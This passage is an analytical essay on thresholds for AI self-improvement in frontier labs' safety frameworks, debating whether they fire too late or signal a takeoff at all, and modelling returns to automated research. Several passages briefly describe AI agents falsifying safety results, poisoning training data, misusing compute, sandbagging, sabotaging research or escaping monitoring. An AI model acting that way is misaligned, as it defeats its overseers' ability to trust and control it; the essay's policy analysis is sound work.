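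Those earlier stages must also last long enough for the company to notice them. Suppose software progress runs at its old pace for six months, at 2x for the next six and at 3x for the six after that. The company makes 6, 12 and 18 months of progress in those periods, or three years of progress in 18 months. Davidson's main warning sign appears only at the end, when the company has already spent six months at the speed he considers dangerous. His shorter test, a year of progress in six months, would have been met just before the speed-up reached 3x, but it applies only if the company is already confident that AI is the cause.

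The time the company needs after the warning depends on what it does next. If it pauses, it needs only enough time to confirm the result and make the decision, because it can build the protections during the pause. If it carries on, it faces the problem described earlier, that the protections take eighteen months to build and the dangers arrive ahead of schedule.

Davidson's proposal avoids this problem by requiring a pause, but real companies might not pause. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's latest safety report, Zvi considers the three leading developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

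## The view that the thresholds fire too late

Critics who think the thresholds come too late still accept having them. They argue that by the time a developer has to act, its AI may have gone through years' worth of progress and its staff may already be using the result.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that models would reach OpenAI's Critical level too late. At this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The post also argues that OpenAI alone decides whether models have reached the level, and that nobody could measure the level as written.

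### What builds up at five times the pace

OpenAI's fivefold test requires the faster pace to last "several months". Four months at 5x would produce as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 pace, and seven months would produce as much as 35. The post takes "several" to mean six months and calls the result roughly three years of progress. That is rounded up from two and a half years. Reaching three years would take just over seven months.

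The post is also generous to OpenAI in assuming that progress jumps straight from the old pace to 5x and stays there. Its author would expect the pace to quickly reach 10x or 20x. A gradual rise to 5x would also add progress before the test period began. If the company spent four months at 2x, four at 3x and four at 4x, it would make 36 months of progress in that year. It would make another 30 in the six months at 5x, for a total of five and a half years of progress in 18 months.

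Thirty months of progress could make models much more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon of the best models doubled every five months in 2024. Thirty months of progress at that rate would bring six doublings, a 64-fold increase. If the company's best model could do 16-hour tasks when the fivefold period began, its best model at the end could do tasks that take a skilled person about six months. A halt at that point would stop the next model but leave the existing ones in place. Employees would be using them, thieves could steal them, and the company might not yet have adequate protections for them.

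At Anthropic's 2x threshold, six months produce only 12 months of progress. OpenAI's test is easier to meet than it looks in one way, because its baseline stays fixed at 2024. If the pace of AI progress has already doubled since then, a further 2.5x speed-up would meet it. Either way, the same amount of progress accumulates during the test.

OpenAI's best answer is that a model can also reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, regardless of the pace of research. If a company builds such an agent before progress reaches 5x, it must halt at that point, and the 20 to 35 months never accumulate. The LessWrong post says that "we can basically ignore" this part of the definition, because a model that does AI research better than the best humans is already too advanced for the warning to come early.

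That is too dismissive. If chips are scarce, a company might have a superhuman research scientist while its overall progress was still well below 5x, and it would then have to halt much sooner than the post's arithmetic implies. But the answer fails if AI speeds up research fivefold while people still make the hardest decisions, which is possible in principle, provided AI does at least four-fifths of the work. The company would then have no superhuman research scientist and no duty to halt until the several months were over.

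### Who decides, and by what measure

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, included outside evaluations for every tracked category except AI self-improvement. SecureBio and a US government centre assessed biological risks, while the security firm Irregular and government institutes in the US and Britain assessed hacking. Apollo, another outside group, checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

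GPT-6.2 seems to have followed the same pattern. In thezvi's review of its system card, outside groups again tested the models on biology and hacking, but the part on self-improvement covers only OpenAI's own tests and two capabilities indexes, one run by Epoch AI. Outsiders can do this kind of work if a company lets them. METR did so in November 2026, when it studied the pace of Anthropic's models.

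Self-assessment matters more when the definition is loose. OpenAI does not say how to judge whether an improvement is as large as its example of a "generational" one, the step from o1 to o3. If it released three modest updates in two months, its staff could disagree in good faith about whether they added up to a generation. They could also disagree about whether four months count as "several", and at 5x, each month of debate would bring another five months' worth of progress.

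OpenAI did not give itself the benefit of the doubt over GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi praised it for admitting that the model met its High level "rather than dodging". This is only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do at Critical, which would disrupt the company much more. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system at High needs safeguards before deployment, whereas Critical would interrupt development itself.

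The LessWrong post also questions whether anyone can measure the pace well enough. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly methods improve in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. The estimate ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold spread in what the post calls the best-measured trend. Many recent gains have come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". For pre-training alone this looks overstated, because a fivefold change is larger than a threefold spread. A more likely problem is that a company could tell that progress had sped up a lot but not whether by 3x or 5x, and OpenAI's promise to halt depends on the difference.

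### A red line at two months

The post proposes a simpler rule, which is to halt development when METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, passes two months, as measured by an independent body. Two months is the author's rough estimate of how long a good researcher, working without AI, needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The author concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and may still be too permissive, but argues that a company should commit in advance to something concrete.

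This rule has advantages over OpenAI's definition. It uses a single number that an outside group already measures, and it doesn't require anyone to work out how much AI has sped up research. It could also take effect before research had sped up much.

However, METR cannot yet measure a horizon close to two months. In May 2026, the month of the post, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times that limit. METR would need much longer tasks, and skilled people would have to attempt them to establish how long they take. Having three people attempt each of 20 two-month tasks would alone take ten years of human work, though many people could share it.

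The time left to build such tests is also short. The post assumes that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months and expresses hope for roughly two years to prepare. At that rate, going from 16 hours to 350 takes only four or five doublings, or about 15 months. Two years would be right for a model that started at about three hours. If AI speeds up its own development, the horizon will reach 350 hours even sooner.

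A company could instead measure the horizon up to 16 hours and extrapolate from there. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date would be off by only one doubling time, or three and a half months at the post's rate. But extrapolation works worst when the trend is changing, as it would in a takeoff. A safer rule would set the threshold within the range METR can measure, which means halting much earlier. The proposal also tracks a model's ability rather than the pace of progress, so a model with a two-month horizon might trigger a halt at a company where a chip shortage was keeping progress slow.

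### Deadlines for protection

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) described their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action" and treated them as deadlines by which developers should already have certain protections. They wrote that developers should start at once because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

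The proposal came out of a two-day workshop held by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation. The year before, an international group of scientists had called for a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They had not settled what meaningful approval would involve, and the workshop took up that question. Its 20 participants came from academia, industry, civil society and government policy in several jurisdictions. Researchers at institutions including Redwood Research in the US and Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China wrote the paper. The group broadly agreed on how the dangers might arise, on two thresholds and on four recommendations. This shows that people from rival countries could agree on a minimum, though agreement among 20 invited experts doesn't establish that they are right.

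The threshold for automation would be crossed when agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The paper defines this as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. To anticipate this, companies would track how much code the agents write, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

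By then, Clymer and colleagues want developers to have met two of their recommendations. First, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and satisfy themselves that the systems are safe, even if AI does much of that work. This guards against AI agents that falsify the results of safety experiments or slip harmful material into training data. Second, developers should have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Both protections have to work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

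OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey result that comes close to the paper's definition. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount, not far short of half, to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power. The survey measured what researchers said they would trade, not the work a company would lose without the agents, and it asked about single teams. Still, OpenAI may have been close to this threshold less than two years after the workshop paper appeared. A company that began preparing only when the paper came out could easily be late.

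The other threshold concerns speed. AI agents cross it if they can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, which is still an enormous amount, and "little" help means a handful of people with generic technical skills. According to the paper, AI may never cross this threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

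The paper says that by this point developers should promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that appears or worsens because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only the company's staff use. Developers should also have security good enough to stop spies, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Otherwise, a thief might use a stolen model to build better ones without hiring a large research team. The paper predicts that reaching this level of security will take years of concerted effort.

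They add three things that companies could measure as signs of this threshold: the pace of improvement in algorithms, how much agents help employees in controlled trials, and how fast scores rise on tests of dangerous capabilities. But they do not propose a specific metric. They write that a developer can see that improvement has levelled off, but may not be able to tell whether a gently rising trend will continue.

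Clymer and colleagues express less concern than the LessWrong post does about companies failing to notice automation. They think automation is unlikely to surprise developers, but that companies may still be unprepared for it and governments may not notice it at all.

### The months before release

Governments are at a disadvantage because most outside testing happens shortly before a company releases a model. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the US and British AI institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track models used inside companies. Testing at that point works better for the risk of public misuse than for the risks of automated AI research, which a model can speed up as soon as the company's own researchers start using it.

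Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it. At the earlier pace of research, a test at release comes after four months of progress. If research is five times faster, the same test comes after 20 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace, and the company may already be well into training the next model with the help of this one. The faster research goes, the more out of date a test at release becomes, even if the wait before release stays at four months.

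A company may also decide not to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a model protects the public, but a rule that requires tests only before release would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself, even if the company uses it heavily for research.

OpenAI's announcement about its High level shows that outsiders may not be able to tell when a threshold was reached. The company published its finding in a system card dated 17 November 2026, but thezvi notes that its staff had already been using GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's Spanish-language report *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This is close to the comparison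 that defines High. OpenAI could ask its staff the same question every month, whether or not it had anything to release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 system card, describes a process that covers part of this gap. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The reviews assess whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. This process should help catch a model that sabotages research or tries to escape, but it is less likely to catch a well-behaved model that makes research go too fast.

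OpenAI has also begun to report on AI's role in its research separately from its releases, in September and again in November 2026. It wants the law to require all AI labs to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI speeding up the development of future AI, with or without human help. Reports at fixed intervals would suit this danger better than tests before release. But quarterly reports could be too slow, because a company working at 5x the usual pace makes 15 months of progress between reports. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's figures unless they could check them.

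### The cost of an earlier alarm

The main argument for a late threshold is that an early one would often give false alarms. Progress is uneven, and a better training method or a delivery of chips can speed it up for a while without starting a runaway process. Suppose a company's pace doubles ten times but keeps climbing after only two of those doublings. A rule that halts development at every doubling would stop the company eight times needlessly. A rule that waits for six months at 5x might never stop it needlessly, but in both dangerous cases it would allow 30 months' worth of progress at the original pace before the halt.

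Each needless halt would make the next one harder to enforce, because competitors would gain ground, researchers would lose patience, and executives would be tempted to raise the threshold. This has some support, since Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold just when it could no longer easily rule out that its models had crossed it. The company had other reasons too, but the timing suggests that a company may not keep an early threshold once its models get close to it.

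According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, AI has improved steadily but unevenly, through many small gains, so models have done very well on benchmarks long before posing the kind of danger that would justify a red line. A developer that stopped whenever a model passed an impressive test would stop too often, which makes it hard to say in advance which test should count.

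Even people who want earlier action consider what is politically acceptable. In the comments under *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one reader gave reasons to stop AI development right away. The person who replied agreed that this would be ideal, but said that a red line in the future was more politically acceptable than one today.

A needless three-month halt delays a company's work and may end its lead, while a halt that comes too late may leave it with models it cannot control or protect from theft. The more likely someone thinks the second outcome is, the more false alarms they will accept, and someone who doubts that a takeoff is possible will accept very few.

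False alarms would also do less damage if an early threshold triggered a milder response than a halt. For example, a doubling of the pace could bring in outside evaluators and monthly measurements, with a halt only if the pace kept rising. Clymer and colleagues suggest strengthening security and control over AI agents step by step as the agents take on more of the research. Little of that work would be wasted if no takeoff came, because companies need to guard against theft and sabotage anyway. But a gradual response works only if a company can add protections as fast as its AI improves, and some of the security Clymer and colleagues call for would take years to build.

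## The view that crossing them does not signal a takeoff

Some sceptics doubt the assumption behind the disputes over early and late thresholds, that crossing one is related to a takeoff. They accept that AI is speeding up AI research, and many expect it to do much more of the work. But they think a developer could cross most of the thresholds and then keep improving its models at a fast, fairly steady pace.

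The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made this case at length in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. He places AI self-improvement on a scale. At one end, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the middle, AI works more autonomously, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The process runs away only at the far end, where returns grow instead of shrinking. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but doubts that it will reach the far end without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

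If he is right, a company could cross several thresholds without getting near a rapid takeoff. OpenAI's High level is about productivity. Anthropic's test of full substitution and Google's automation level require AI that can do researchers' jobs, but a company could have such AI and still find improvements harder and harder to make.

### Tools that build better tools

Programmers use compilers, which turn readable code into instructions for a chip, to write better compilers. Early compilers saved a great deal of work by automating this translation, but the rest of a programmer's job still took time, and no runaway process followed.

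Two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, the economist Noah Smith published *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on Noahpinion. It gives electrification and computerised machinery as further examples. Productivity rose very fast where people adopted them, and then the gains ran out fairly quickly. Smith was writing about the economy, but something similar could happen inside an AI company. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to building their successors, but that companies will get more waste and repetition as they add agents and computing power.

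But AI keeps taking over new parts of the job, whereas compilers took over only one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that with each recent release AI has taken on more research tasks that people used to do. Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by 2026 OpenAI was reporting an AI-generated proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel attributes this progress to AI's ability to practise thousands of times on any problem whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks AI research has many such problems. This is plausible for making code run faster, but less so for ideas that researchers can judge only in a very large training run, because no company can afford thousands of those runs.

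### One rise in the pace, or many

Progress might double in speed and then stay at the new speed. Something like this may have happened already, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in performance and improvement two to three times as fast as before, though one of its four measures, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. No takeoff followed, and as of August 2026, according to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

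A threshold based only on pace might have given a false alarm at that point. Anthropic's probably would not have been crossed, because it also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling.

One fast year can be followed by very different futures. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 10 points a year on some index and then gain 20 in one year. The table shows the total gain from the start of the fast year.

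| What happened | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| The pace doubled once | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| The pace doubles every year | 20 | 60 | 140 |

Only the last row looks like the start of a takeoff. Anthropic tries to exclude the others by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, but that is a forecast, which the first year's total cannot confirm or rule out. Monthly scores would help identify a one-off jump, but not whether a steady doubling was about to accelerate.

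Impressions of acceleration are even less reliable. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos two months after that. He wrote that this felt like an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone looking only at public models could make a case for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. thezvi's answer is that Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that story. They do make a one-off jump less likely. But a single year of faster gains fits the second row of the table as well as the third, because the two rows differ only from the second year on.

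Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, also responds to the second row. When progress doubles, researchers use up the easy discoveries faster, and each new one takes more work. Meanwhile, the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. Cotra (2026) therefore reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. AI could be helping more every month even if the pace levels off at 2x.

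Sceptics can use the same reasoning to argue that the pace should fall back if AI's help stops growing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, even as progress has accelerated. Nobody can tell from a doubling alone whether AI's help will grow fast enough to overcome these rising costs.

### What OpenAI's models do alone

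Naam also looked at figures OpenAI published in September on how often its models finished real internal research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. The time horizon at 80% success was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were close to the average for that period.

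Benchmarks had suggested that AI could complete much longer tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's index, Naam estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do the same for tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own research. He grants that the tasks differ but doesn't think this explains such a large gap. In Anthropic's data, AI also collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

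This is good evidence that neither company was close to fully autonomous AI research, but much weaker evidence that research was not speeding up. An AI system that can't finish a four-hour task alone still saves a researcher most of that time if correcting it takes 30 minutes. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. The horizon can also stay flat while models improve if researchers give better models harder tasks, since two tasks that each take a person 15 minutes may differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. Naam's figures stop in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

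### More code, but how much more progress?

*RSI Is the New AGI* recounts Anthropic's reports that its code output per person had reached eight times its earlier level by 2026 and that Claude writes 80% of the code. These figures do not necessarily signal a takeoff, because code is only an input to research.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which someone normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of the tools from changes that affected the whole company.

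Output barely changed when the officer set the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer gained experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Meanwhile, the load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did. Pull requests vary in size and value, so a doubling in their number does not show that the software improved twice as fast.

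In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If AI research worked the same way, a company could write almost three times as much code but deliver only 30% more finished improvements.

These studies are a good reason not to treat reaching OpenAI's High level as strong evidence of a takeoff, since that level requires only a productivity gain. They matter less for the 2x and 5x thresholds, which depend on how fast the models improve rather than how much code is written. They also don't show that AI tools have little effect. At the software company, a measurement taken in the first few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

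### Catching up and training for the test

A company's index can rise faster even if the frontier of AI is not advancing any faster. Suppose the world's best model gains 15 points a year. A company starts level with it but gains only 10 points a year for two years, which leaves it 10 points behind. The company then adopts methods its rivals have already proved and gains 20 points in a year. Its pace has doubled, but its best model is still 5 points behind, and the world's best model is still gaining 15 points a year.

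This could explain some of Anthropic's doubling. METR compared the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It acknowledged that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Epoch AI's scores are very slight evidence that Anthropic lost a lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of any non-reasoning model in October 2024, at 134.3 points, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2 two months later, but the uncertainty on the Claude score is more than four points either way.

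Catching up is probably only part of the explanation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

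Anthropic's current threshold also offers some protection against a slow baseline, because it requires progress at least twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic may be catching up with its rivals, which is a reason to check first whether 2024–2025 was a slow period by its own standards. If the company draws level with them and keeps up the new pace, catching up can no longer explain that pace.

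An index can also mislead if companies train for the tests. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes popular benchmarks as training goals and says that fast-rising scores would be far more impressive on tests that developers had not seen. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report a related caveat from METR that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier ones.

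Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this limit would remain even if AI research were fully automated. AI needs practice to get good at most things, and for most things companies lack the data to practise on. Simulations would not solve the problem, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. On this view, AI might improve extremely fast at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at everything else. It would then fall short of Good's machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It could still do harm, because AI might also improve quickly at breaking into computers, where a computer can check whether an attempt has worked.

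Smith objected that METR's findings rely on Anthropic's own index and on unpublished data, so outsiders have to guess how much to believe, but he did not try to refute them. METR partly concedes this objection in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), acknowledging that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The report still weakens one of the arguments that Smith attributes to Naam, that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up.

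### What a false alarm would cost

IFP takes a middle position. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP examined the letter's claims and found evidence for rapid progress towards automating AI research. For example, in one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time.

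IFP found it much less clear how far automation would speed up AI capabilities or add to severe risks. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend since Mythos, but Epoch AI's did not. IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate. In that case, a company could pass Anthropic's test of full substitution without any speed-up.

A threshold that often gives false alarms can still justify a cheap response, though it may not justify an expensive one. To take invented figures, if halting development for three months costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm in a real takeoff, the halt breaks even when the chance of a takeoff is 5%, meaning that 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. If bringing in outside evaluators costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%. These calculations leave out the loss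 of trust after repeated false alarms.

The expensive responses could also harm the public. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for diseases. It also warns that doing nothing might lead a frightened public to demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who include the IFP report's lead authors, therefore use *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* to propose steps that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks of automated AI research prove unlikely. If a company crossed a threshold, they would encourage it to move researchers and chips from the riskiest work to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. That work would have some value even if the alarm proved false.

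Smith doubts that even a true alarm would help much. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he argues, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from, say, 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, which he calls "small potatoes". But Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a delay of two to five years could make the difference in whether those practices were ready.

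Smith also expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at today's steady rate, and sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous. This is a reason to take a doubling seriously even if no takeoff follows. In the earlier example, a steady 2x was enough to make the developer's protections late.

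## Whether a speed-up would feed on itself

A company whose progress has doubled in speed might stay at that speed, slow down again or keep accelerating. The outcome depends mainly on how much each improvement in AI helps find the next one, and how much harder the next one is to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Economists already had a model for similar questions about other technologies, and several groups have now applied it to AI.

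### Automating part of the work

If AI instantly does the work that used to take up a share f of research time, projects take 1 − f of the time they used to, so research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. This is why AI doing two-thirds of the work gave a 3x speed-up in the earlier example. A 2x speed-up requires AI to do half of the work, 5x requires 80% and 10x requires 90%.

Each further step of automation speeds up research more than the last. If AI took over another tenth of the original work each year, starting from half, the pace of research would go from 2x to 2.5x, 3.3x, 5x and then 10x. This would look like a runaway process even if better AI did not make the next step of automation come any sooner.

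The formula ignores the time AI takes to do its work and the time people take to check it, which makes the real speed-up smaller. It also ignores two things that would make the speed-up larger: people who no longer write code can move to the tasks AI can't do, and a company can do more of whatever AI has made easier, such as testing ten versions of a program instead of one. The formula assumes that a given amount of research always brings the same amount of progress, which stops being true if ideas get harder to find. At f = 1 it gives an infinite speed, but something else, such as the supply of chips, would then limit the speed.

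### When AI does all the research

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that allows for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it as the starting point for their models of AI progress. Let S be the level of a company's software, so that when S doubles, the company needs half as much computing power to get the same result. Let L be its research effort. Then:

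growth rate of S ∝ L^λ ÷ S^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. It is probably below 1, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and some work is hard to divide. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of S makes progress about a quarter slower, unless effort rises to compensate.

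While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. In the simplest version of the model, L doubles whenever S does, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. With the values swapped, each takes about 15% longer. The table shows how many months each doubling of software would take if the first took a year.

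| λ | β | r = λ/β | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |

The row that applies depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, a doubling of effort brings more than one doubling of software, which brings more than one further doubling of effort, and so on. Good's 1965 argument left out the condition that r must be above 1.

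### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1. They use an estimate that pre-training methods became three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort also tripled each year. They base that assumption on the growth of AI companies' staff, which was two- to threefold a year, and of the world's stock of AI chips, which was slightly more than threefold. But they also list other estimates of software progress, which would give very different values of r with the same assumption about effort.

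| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training and use | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training and use | 2.1 |

These values of r range from ones at which a speed-up would fade to ones at which it would accelerate sharply. The figures for research effort are at least as uncertain. Headcounts include staff who don't do research, and companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for their own researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding help had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than the estimates assume, a given rate of progress implies a lower r.

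*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) cites higher estimates of r. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The estimates come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial.

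All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research and the supply of chips was growing fast. Some of the progress came from the experiments that the extra chips allowed. If the number of automated researchers grows while the number of chips stays the same, each doubling of researchers may bring less progress than doubling staff and chips together did. An r above 1 in the historical data therefore doesn't guarantee a runaway process on a fixed supply of chips.

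### Why chips might set the pace

Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs of its released models. Nearly all the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and five of those experiments usually lead to an improvement. A million AI researchers could propose far more experiments, but the company could still run only 100. The researchers could choose better ones, catch bugs beforehand and stop hopeless experiments early. If every experiment then succeeded, progress would be 20 times as fast, but adding another million researchers would not speed it up further.

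Whether the company stays at 100 experiments depends on how much computing power each one needs. When better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run 200 experiments on models of that ability. But it will also use the new methods to train a better model in its largest run. If an experiment is informative only when it uses at least a hundredth of the computing power of that run, the company can still run only 100.

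Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

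One reply is that researchers can already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and may get better at it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster. These replies are plausible for changes that work the same way at every model size, but weaker for changes that help only in very large models.

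Such changes may be common. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones, a result Cunningham and colleagues discuss. In an extreme version, a model's capability would equal its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 10 units of training compute would then get 50 units of capability at an efficiency of 5, and 100 at an efficiency of 10. Further gains in efficiency would add nothing until the company bought more chips. However, companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If they ran short of chips, they might look for other methods.

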